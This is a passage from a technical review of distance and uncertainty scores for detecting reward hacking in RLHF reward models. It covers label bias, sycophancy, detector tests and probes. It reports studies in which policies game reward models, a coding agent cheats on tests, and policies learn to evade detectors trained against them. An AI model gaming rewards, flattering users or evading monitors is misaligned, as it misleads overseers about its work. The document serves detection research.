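### Four cases

The table shows how distance and accuracy can combine for the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?"

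| Distance from the training data | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Right | A short, accurate answer gets a high score. |
| Near | Wrong | A padded version of the same answer gets a higher score, because annotators favoured long answers throughout the data. |
| Far | Right | An answer that gives the size of each benefit and the strength of the evidence, in a format the data lack, gets the highest score and deserves it. |
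| Far | Wrong | A string of gibberish gets a high score. |

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes known reward hacking as mostly exploiting superficial features of ordinary language. If that is right, most known hacks resemble a padded answer more than gibberish, and distance scores will often miss them.

Unfamiliarity makes errors more likely, but in Dai and colleagues' experiment the proxy reward model still got about a quarter of the familiar pairs wrong.

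The guard model scored Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations correctly, but their large Mahalanobis distances caused false alarms. Similarly, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that many outliers in an ordinary reward model were not hacks.

### Wrong labels on a well-covered feature

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding measures padding, which has no effect on a response's true quality. In each of n training pairs, one response has one more unit of padding than the other, and the two are equally good. Annotators choose the padded response 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5 points, so the reward head learns a weight of about 0.5 on padding when the correct weight is zero. It then overrates a response with 3 units of padding by about 1.5 points.

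The confidence width for those 3 units is 3/√(n + λ). The table shows what happens with λ = 1 as the developer collects more pairs.

| Pairs | Confidence width | Error | b needed to cover the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 50 |

The largest b that Zhang and colleagues tried for AdvPO, 3.9, wouldn't cover the error even with 100 pairs. More data narrow the width around the wrong weight, because the width measures how precisely the labels determine the weight, on the assumption that the labels reflect true quality.

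The Mahalanobis distance doesn't shrink as the data grow, but it doesn't detect the error either. If padding has a standard deviation of 1.5 units in the reference set, being 3 units above the average adds only 4 to a response's D², which is negligible when D² averages 4,096. The response's nearest neighbours will probably be other padded responses.

The usual proxy-and-gold experiments can't detect this problem because the same gold model supplies the labels and judges the results, so the labels can't be biased relative to the gold scores. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of their pairs at random, which pulls preferences towards 50% and compresses the scores but doesn't create a preference for padding. Such experiments probably overstate how many errors a distance score would catch with human labels.

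Uncertainty estimates can also miss errors that don't come from labels. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that most methods estimate only how much a model's predictions would vary if it were retrained, and leave out errors that every training run would share. In one of their simulations, regularization prevented an ensemble from learning a rapidly changing function, so its members' predictions were systematically wrong even though their disagreement stayed low.

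### How a flaw spreads without outliers

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study label bias in the limit of unlimited data. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response to a prompt, there are log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when these log-odds are positive on average.

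The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when annotators favour agreement in most comparisons. If they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction. But if the average is positive, collecting more labels from the same annotators won't change its sign.

Optimization can make sycophancy more common without producing any unfamiliar responses, because it can raise the probability of responses the SFT model already gives. Suppose the SFT model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its responses, and agreement earns 1.5 extra points of reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's SFT probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If nothing else affects the reward, the share of agreeing responses rises to 53% with β = 1 and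 to 83% with β = 0.5.

A developer could still notice the change by comparing averages. A single agreeing response is only two standard deviations from the SFT mean on this feature, but with β = 1, the average over 1,000 policy responses would be 26 standard errors from it. The developer would then know that the policy had changed, but not whether the change was bad or which scores to doubt.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

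They also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy at the SFT model's level. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, which would be 1.5 points in the example. Unlike a distance penalty, it targets the error directly, but it requires a reliable detector for such agreement, so the developer must already know about the flaw.

### How biased are human preferences?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The added features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

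The training data partly explain this. When only one response in a pair contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. If the responses were otherwise equal, these rates would correspond to leads of 0.64 and 0.18 points.

But biased labels can't be the whole explanation. The training data was more imbalanced for lists than for jargon, yet the reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's, while they disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time.

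One possible reason is that jargon tended to occur with something annotators valued, such as expertise. The confidence width can detect this missing-data problem. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one response has one more unit of both jargon and expertise. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. With λ = 1, a response with 3 units of each has a width of 0.30, while one with 3 units of jargon and no expertise has a width of 2.1. Adding ten pairs that differ only in jargon would reduce the second width to 0.87, and accurate labels on those pairs would also start to correct the weight on jargon.

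Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on this kind of data, adding pairs in which the preferred response was ranked above a version of the rejected response rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench, but disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that patterns favoured by the reward model spread to most of a policy's responses, and that retraining the reward model on the behaviours the researchers had discovered did not prevent hacking.

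Human preferences may be less biased towards agreement than researchers often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured this bias in 41,783 interactions from three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

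The size of the bias also depended on the judges and what they judged. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer therefore has to measure label bias in the dataset they use.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when data contains many valid claims, agreement can be rewarded because the claims are correct, yet a reward model can still learn from this that agreement is good in general. As with jargon and expertise, a large width could be a sign of this, but only if the embedding represents agreement and correctness separately.

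### Biases along directions in the embedding

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model's biases lie along single directions in its embedding space. To find a direction for length, they subtracted the average embedding of concise correct solutions to school mathematics problems from that of verbose correct ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They then replaced each embedding e with e − (p·e)p. If the reward head φ is linear, this subtracts (φ·p)(p·e) from the score, where φ·p is the head's weight on the direction and p·e is the response's position along it. If the weight is wrong, the error has the same form as in the padding example.

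The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise solution | Verbose solution | Verbose, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

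DeBERTa, the oldest model, rewards verbosity. The other four penalize it, apparently because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Removing one direction brought the verbose and concise results closer together in every model, though only slightly in the last.

Fein and colleagues didn't measure distances, but the verbose solutions averaged 477 words, which isn't unusual for a chatbot. Even when a response does look unusual, a distance penalty can only lower its score. Such a penalty would partly correct DeBERTa's error on verbose solutions but make the other models' errors worse.

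Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with correct suggestions. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information. If so, the confidence width can't separate the two either, and a response that agrees with a user's mistake may look as well covered as one that agrees with a fact.

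### When the encoder drops what matters

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can't score a response correctly if its encoder has discarded the feature that matters, as in feature collapse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The classifier wasn't trained to tell dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped.

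Li and colleagues also examined larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of ordinary images and outliers, which a real detector can't do because the outliers aren't available in advance. Even this classifier made many errors on difficult outliers, so the embeddings had probably lost some of the information needed to distinguish them from ordinary images.

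Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. When the researchers kept only the principal components that best revealed a particular set of outliers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components chosen for one set of outliers could worsen detection of another, so selecting components this way doesn't help a developer who can't predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

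Li and colleagues also tested a Laplace approximation for the last layer, the Bayesian version of the confidence width. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and outlier detection got worse, approaching that of a model with no uncertainty estimate. They consider this a basic flaw in using such estimates to detect outliers. For a reward model, though, the shrinkage is partly correct, because more comparisons determine the head's weights better. The smaller uncertainty is misleading only about errors that more comparisons can't fix, such as those from label bias and lost features.

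They argue more broadly that a large distance shows only that an input has unusual features, not that it comes from another distribution. This leaves open whether distance is useful for reward models, where the aim is to find wrong scores. Missing an outlier does no harm if the feature the model discarded has no effect on the true reward. Most of their evidence also comes from image classifiers, whose training discards different information from a reward model's.

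### Does being close to the data increase uncertainty?

*Pessimism's Paradox* appears to show embedding distance falling as reward hacking increases, the opposite of what a measure of uncertainty should do. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference data at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. From the least to the most conservative policy, the average cosine distance from the centre of the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the ensemble's disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09 and a measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 146.

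This is weak evidence against distance scores. With only three policies, the order could be due to chance. A response can also be close to the average embedding without being close to any of the data, which is especially likely here because the responses solved school mathematics problems while the training data covered many kinds of request. The measure is also crude because it averages embeddings over tokens, uses only one member of the ensemble, and calculates the centre from only about 220 training examples.

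The paper's explanation of the hacking is also inconsistent. It attributes the hacking partly to conservative policies producing responses outside the reward models' training distribution, but it measured those responses as closer to the centre. It also cites a loss of variety in the policy's word choices, but the three policies had nearly the same entropy before the second stage of training, and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. A better test would compare each response's Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances with the error on that response.

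### What caution costs

A defender of distance penalties can accept most of these objections and still argue that the largest possible error grows with distance. Penalizing distance therefore helps avoid responses whose scores could be far too high, even when the error on each response is unknown. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds the practical argument that a developer can't list every possible way to hack a reward model, but can collect examples of good, typical responses and use distance from them instead.

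This is a good argument for some caution, but it has two limits. The ceiling on the reward model's error includes its error on nearby training responses, so label bias raises the ceiling by an unknown amount everywhere, even close to the training data. The penalty also lowers the scores of good novel responses as much as those of hacks at the same distance.

Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 3, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 4. Choosing the unfamiliar answer gains one point if the estimate is right, but loses two if the answer is a hack with a true reward of 1. A penalty large enough to reject all such unfamiliar answers raises the average true reward only if fewer than two-thirds of them are as good as estimated. The penalty lowers the average by 0.4 points if 80% are, and raises it by 1.1 if 30% are.

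The share of good answers among distant, high-scoring ones probably falls during training, as the policy finds more answers that the reward model overrates. A fixed penalty could therefore be too strict early on and too lenient later. Hahami and colleagues note that researchers usually present uncertainty penalties as heuristics, with little guidance on which to choose or how to set their strength. Sun and colleagues tested penalties with a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and found that a weight of 10 worked best. With a weight of 50, the policy failed to explore and didn't learn a stable strategy.

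*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes an earlier method for keeping the overall distribution of selected responses close to the original policy's, which can block better responses that are only slightly unusual. Its own method penalizes individual responses instead, but a good response still loses points for being unusual. The paper's accuracy results can't show much of this harm, because they come from problems with one correct answer, where a routine solution is worth as much as an original one. The harm is probably greater in creative writing or research, where originality can be part of what makes a response good.

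Responses in an uncommon style may also lose points twice. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate, positively or negatively, with how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If a reward model already underrates a style, a distance penalty will further lower the scores of responses in that style whenever it is rare in the reference set.

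A developer can avoid penalizing some good novel answers by sending distant, high-scoring responses to annotators or a stronger judge. This takes more time and money per response than an automatic penalty, but the new labels can also be used to train the reward model to score similar responses better.

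## Testing a distance score before relying on it

Whether a distance score is worth using depends on how well it tracks a particular reward model's errors, and the developer can measure this. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least time and compute, so that the developer can reject a score with a basic fault before training a policy.

### Check that ordinary responses get ordinary scores

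The first test uses preference pairs that the reward model didn't train on. A threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses should flag about 1% of the responses in these pairs. If it flags far more, the likely cause is a noisy covariance estimate, which inflates distances on new data.

The overall false alarm rate can hide a problem with one kind of response. If poems make up 4% of the data, a rate of 20% for poems and 0.2% for everything else still averages about 1%. The developer should therefore compute the rate separately for each task, language and range of lengths.

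It also helps to test the score on harmless responses of kinds that the reference set lacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detector that groups safe responses into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. The detector separated unsafe responses from familiar safe ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94, depending on the language model. Adding two new kinds of harmless text to the safe responses lowered the AUROC to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means the unsafe responses tended to look more ordinary than the safe ones.

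Chen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the distances within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. Rescaling worked because the unsafe and the new harmless texts mostly fell into different clusters.

### Check whether distance predicts wrong choices

The second test checks whether the reward model chooses the wrong response more often in distant pairs, so it needs one distance for each pair. For the confidence width, the developer should use the width of the difference between the two responses. For other distances, the larger of the two responses' distances is a reasonable choice, since an error in either score can reverse the preference.

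The developer can summarize the result as an AUROC for separating the pairs the reward model gets wrong from those it gets right. Unlike *RewardUQ*'s ranking score, the AUROC doesn't increase just because the reward model is accurate. Agnimo and colleagues recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are rare. This curve shows how the share of flagged cases that are errors changes with the threshold.

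Noisy labels make a good distance score look poor. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 10% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random. The model will then disagree with the labels on 26% of pairs, but fewer than a third of those disagreements will be real errors. A distance with an AUROC of 0.80 for real errors would have an AUROC of only 0.58 for disagreements with the labels. With 1,000 pairs, a useless distance will usually get between 0.46 and 0.54 by chance, so 0.58 would be detectable but easy to dismiss. Having several people relabel a few hundred pairs gives a much clearer answer.

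Another useful measure is the reward model's accuracy after discarding the most distant pairs. Suppose the model is right on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer discards the 200 most distant. If the model is right on 624 of the remaining 800, its accuracy has risen from 75% to 78%. Discarding pairs at random would leave it at about 75%, and discarding only errors would raise it to 94%, so discarding by distance achieves 16% of the possible improvement. Agnimo and colleagues repeat this for every discard rate and summarize the results in one number, the prediction-rejection ratio.

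The developer should run the same test using the size of the predicted reward difference instead of the distance, discarding the pairs with the smallest differences. If that works just as well, the distance adds nothing here.

A distance score that passes a test on held-out pairs could still fail on a policy's responses, because those pairs contain few responses as extreme as the ones optimization produces. If annotators share a bias, the test also counts their biased choices as correct.

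### Compare responses from the same training step

The third test needs a gold reward model and a policy trained against the proxy. It measures whether distance predicts the proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward:

1. Save the policy at about five training steps, some before the gold reward peaks and some after.
2. At each step, sample eight responses to each of 300 held-out prompts.
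3. Compute the proxy reward, gold reward and distance of every response. Rescale the two rewards so that they vary equally among SFT responses to the same prompt.
4. For each prompt at each step, compute the rank correlation between distance and gap over the eight responses. Then average the correlations over prompts, separately for each step.

With 300 prompts, chance alone will rarely move a step's average correlation by more than 0.04. Comparing responses to the same prompt also removes the arbitrary constant that each reward model adds to all its scores for that prompt.

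Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used a similar design to test detectors of cheating by a coding agent. They computed the AUROC separately for each programming problem and then averaged. One detector, a fine-tuned code model, had an AUROC for successful cheating of 0.929 when they pooled all problems, but only 0.737 within problems. Three of the 190 problems supplied 80% of the successful cheating, so a detector could do well on the pooled data just by recognizing those problems.

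### Why a correlation across a whole run is weak evidence

The correlations that Zhang and colleagues reported for AdvPO are weak evidence because distance, response length, KL divergence and the proxy-gold gap all tend to rise during training.

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, and the average distance and the average gap both rise by 1 from each checkpoint to the next. Within a checkpoint, distance and gap are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the ten pairs of averages is then exactly 1, and the correlation over all individual responses is 0.89. But choosing among responses from one checkpoint by their distance would work no better than chance.

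KL divergence could track a whole run just as well as a distance score. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. For a given reward model, KL divergence alone may therefore be a good guide to the average gap.

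To show that distance can flag a whole run as overoptimized, a developer needs several runs, including some that don't overoptimize, and has to check whether distance separates the two groups at the same KL divergence.

### Compare the distance with cheaper scores and an ensemble

The proxy reward itself is an easily overlooked baseline. If it equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, its correlation with the gap is 0.71, because responses with favorable noise have both a high proxy reward and a large gap. Any distance that increases with the proxy reward will then appear to predict errors. The other baselines that take little compute are the response's length, its log-probability under the SFT model, and its contribution to the KL penalty.

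A fair comparison would predict the gap from all of these other predictors on half the prompts, then add the distance and check whether predictions improve on the other half. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a simple model using 22 features of the final code files had an average within-problem AUROC of 0.985, and the best detector using only the agent's internal states scored 0.987. Combining the file features with several internal-state detectors raised the AUROC to 0.997, so the internal states did add information, but much less than one would expect from their score alone.

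Length needs particular care because it can affect both the distance and the gold standard. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the AUROC is systematically wrong if an uncertainty score and the measure of correctness share a bias. In their question-answering tests, length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when they measured correctness by word overlap or text similarity with a reference answer. It came last when they used a language model as the judge, the measure that agreed best with human annotators. Similarly, if a gold reward model underrates long responses and distance increases with length, distance will look better than it is. Repeating the test with a second gold standard that has different biases would help reveal this.

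A distance score can also depend on an accidental cue. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. They fitted detectors only to Alice prompts, so a detector could flag Bob prompts simply because the name was unfamiliar. When they used a variety of names for each character and tested on new names, the Mahalanobis distance did worse or no better on every task but one.

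Even then, its average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the detectors worked well on arithmetic but were close to chance on city populations and sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. A developer should therefore test on several kinds of flaw. Trying several distances is less informative, because results for the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

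The comparison method that needs the most compute is an ensemble, such as the five reward models Coste and colleagues used. Its members should start from the same base model as the proxy and train on the same preferences, so that a poor result from the ensemble isn't due to a weaker base model. A distance score that only matches the ensemble is still useful, because it takes much less compute.

### What a false alarm rate means in practice

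Suppose 5% of responses are hacks, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of ordinary responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags an average of 40 of the 50 hacks and 47.5 of the 950 ordinary responses, so only 46% of the flagged responses are hacks. The table shows how this share changes with the hack rate.

| Share of hacks | Hacks flagged per 1,000 | Ordinary responses flagged per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
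|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

When hacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more hacks. If hacks make up 5% of cases, a detector that catches every hack with a 5% false alarm rate would be right in only 51% of its alarms. A detector that catches 80% of hacks with a 1% false alarm rate would be right in 81%.

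This detector would work well as an alarm for a training run. If the share of hacks rises from zero to 5%, the share of flagged responses rises from 5% to 8.75%. In a sample of 1,000 responses, that increase is more than five standard errors, so the developer would notice it even though most flagged responses are not hacks. The comparison only works if the prompts stay the same, because new topics can also raise the share of flagged responses.

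As a filter, the detector would reduce the share of hacks from 5% to 1.1%, but more than half of the responses it removed would be ordinary. Losing them is acceptable if the developer can easily generate replacements, but worse if the removed responses include most of the unusual good ones. In best-of-N selection, hacks will be more common among the winning responses than among all responses, so the developer should measure both error rates on the winners.

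A penalty is the most demanding use of a distance score because the policy learns from it. If one-fifth of hacks escape the penalty, training will favour those hacks, and the detector's success rate will fall. Jiang and colleagues observed this with a detector based on word frequencies. Its AUROC for separating cheating from honest solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 after 240 steps of training against it. By then the agent cheated in 46% of the solutions that passed the tests, mostly in code without comments. A detector based on internal states, left out of the penalty, still flagged 96% of this cheating. A developer who penalizes distance should likewise keep another detector out of the penalty, and repeat the same-step test on a policy trained with the penalty.

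The strength of the penalty matters as much as the accuracy of the score. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a cheating score between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a cheating solution that passed still earned at least 0.5 points, while an honest failure earned at most zero. In one setting, 81% of passing solutions cheated with λ = 0.5, almost the same as without a penalty, compared with 3% with λ = 10.

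### Distances compared with detectors trained on labels

A developer who has found some hacks can also train a detector on them. Chen and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe responses. Both used the same internal vectors. The table shows the AUROC and the percentage of unsafe responses caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

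| Language model | Distance, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Distance, caught | Probe, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.993 | 45.8 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.972 | 40.9 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 45.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.990 | 42.1 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.983 | 64.1 | 94.2 |

The AUROCs look fairly close, but the probe caught about twice as many unsafe responses on most models. The unsafe responses were harmful or toxic texts rather than reward hacks, though, and the probe had the advantage of labelled unsafe examples.

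Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used a probe to detect reward hacking by agents that solve command-line tasks. They trained a 14-million-parameter encoder to turn each transcript into an embedding of 128 numbers. Training placed two transcripts closer together the more their labels agreed. The labels recorded whether the agent had earned the reward, whether it had hacked, and whether its instructions had told it to hack. Distances in this space therefore depend on labelled hacks, unlike a Mahalanobis distance from preference data.

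A linear probe on the embedding had an AUROC of 0.947 on new tasks and caught 83% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the transcripts without hacks. If 5% of transcripts were hacks, about 47% of those it flagged would be hacks, much as in the worked example. On a slightly easier test set, the probe caught 91% of hacks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the probe costs about one ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the GPT-5.4 judge.

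The probe relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, its AUROC fell to 0.621, and an encoder trained without the text reached only 0.763. The probe was also easy to manipulate. In one artificial sequence, changing a single token raised its predicted probability of hacking from 0.3% to 87.7%.

Detectors trained on labels may also fail on new kinds of data. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and related behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to recognize hacks, each time holding out one of six sources for testing. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC on the held-out sources from 0.859 to 0.895. AUROC rose for five sources, by between 0.005 and 0.239, but fell by 0.140 for School of Reward Hacks, a set of short writing and coding tasks with exploitable scoring rules.

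Training a detector on free-form responses also didn't help it with multiple-choice questions, or vice versa. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.999 on new ones but 0.492 on free-form responses, down from 0.783 before training. Fine-tuning made the detector much more confident in some of its mistakes, which matters if a developer uses its probabilities as a penalty.

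Belenky and colleagues' results, and much of *RH-Detect*, concern agent transcripts rather than the embeddings of preference reward models. An agent often inspects the tests before cheating, which leaves evidence in the transcript. A flattering or padded answer contains no such step, so similar detectors might do worse on such answers.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a preference reward model's embeddings. They trained one policy to exploit the reward model while avoiding detection, and trained the detector to tell that policy's responses from preferred responses in the preference data. They then trained a new policy, multiplying each reward by a power of the detector's estimated probability that the response was genuine.

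With Llama 3.1 8B, the new policy gave sycophantic answers 36.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% under ordinary PPO, 49.8% with an ensemble and 43.7% with InfoRM. Its helpfulness score was almost the same as under PPO. But Beigi and colleagues didn't compare their detector with a distance penalty. The detector may also have partly learned to recognize who wrote a response, since the genuine examples and the hacks came from different sources. Multiplying the reward is also risky when rewards can be negative, a problem that subtracting a penalty avoids. For example, a multiplier of 0.1 would raise a suspected hack's reward from −4 to −0.4.

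A developer can use both a probe and a distance score on the same stored embeddings. The probe is better at catching known hacks, while the distance score needs no examples of hacks and may catch some new ones. To estimate how well the probe will catch new hacks, the developer should leave one kind of hack out of its training data and test on that kind.

### Common symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
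|---|---|---|
| The score flags most held-out responses | Too little data for the covariance | Add shrinkage and set the threshold on held-out data |
| The score flags nearly everything in one language or task | The reference set lacks it | Collect preferences for it and retrain the reward model |
| Distance mostly reflects the topic | The prompt dominates the embedding | Subtract baseline responses to the same prompt |
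| One coordinate determines the nearest neighbours | A rogue dimension | Standardize the coordinates |
| A few reference responses are neighbours of everything | Hubs | Try local scaling or a Mahalanobis distance |
| Flags change greatly with λ | The data barely cover the directions that matter | Collect comparisons that vary in those directions |
| All distances shift after retraining | The stored embeddings are out of date | Embed the reference set again and reset the threshold |
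| Distance tracks the gap over a run but not within a step | Both rise with training | Use distance only to monitor runs, and compare it with KL divergence |
| Known hacks look ordinary | Biased labels, feature collapse or hacks in the reference set | Check the labels and reference set, and train a probe on known hacks |
| Hacks return while the penalty stays low | The policy has learned to avoid detection | Stop the run and check it with a detector left out of the penalty |
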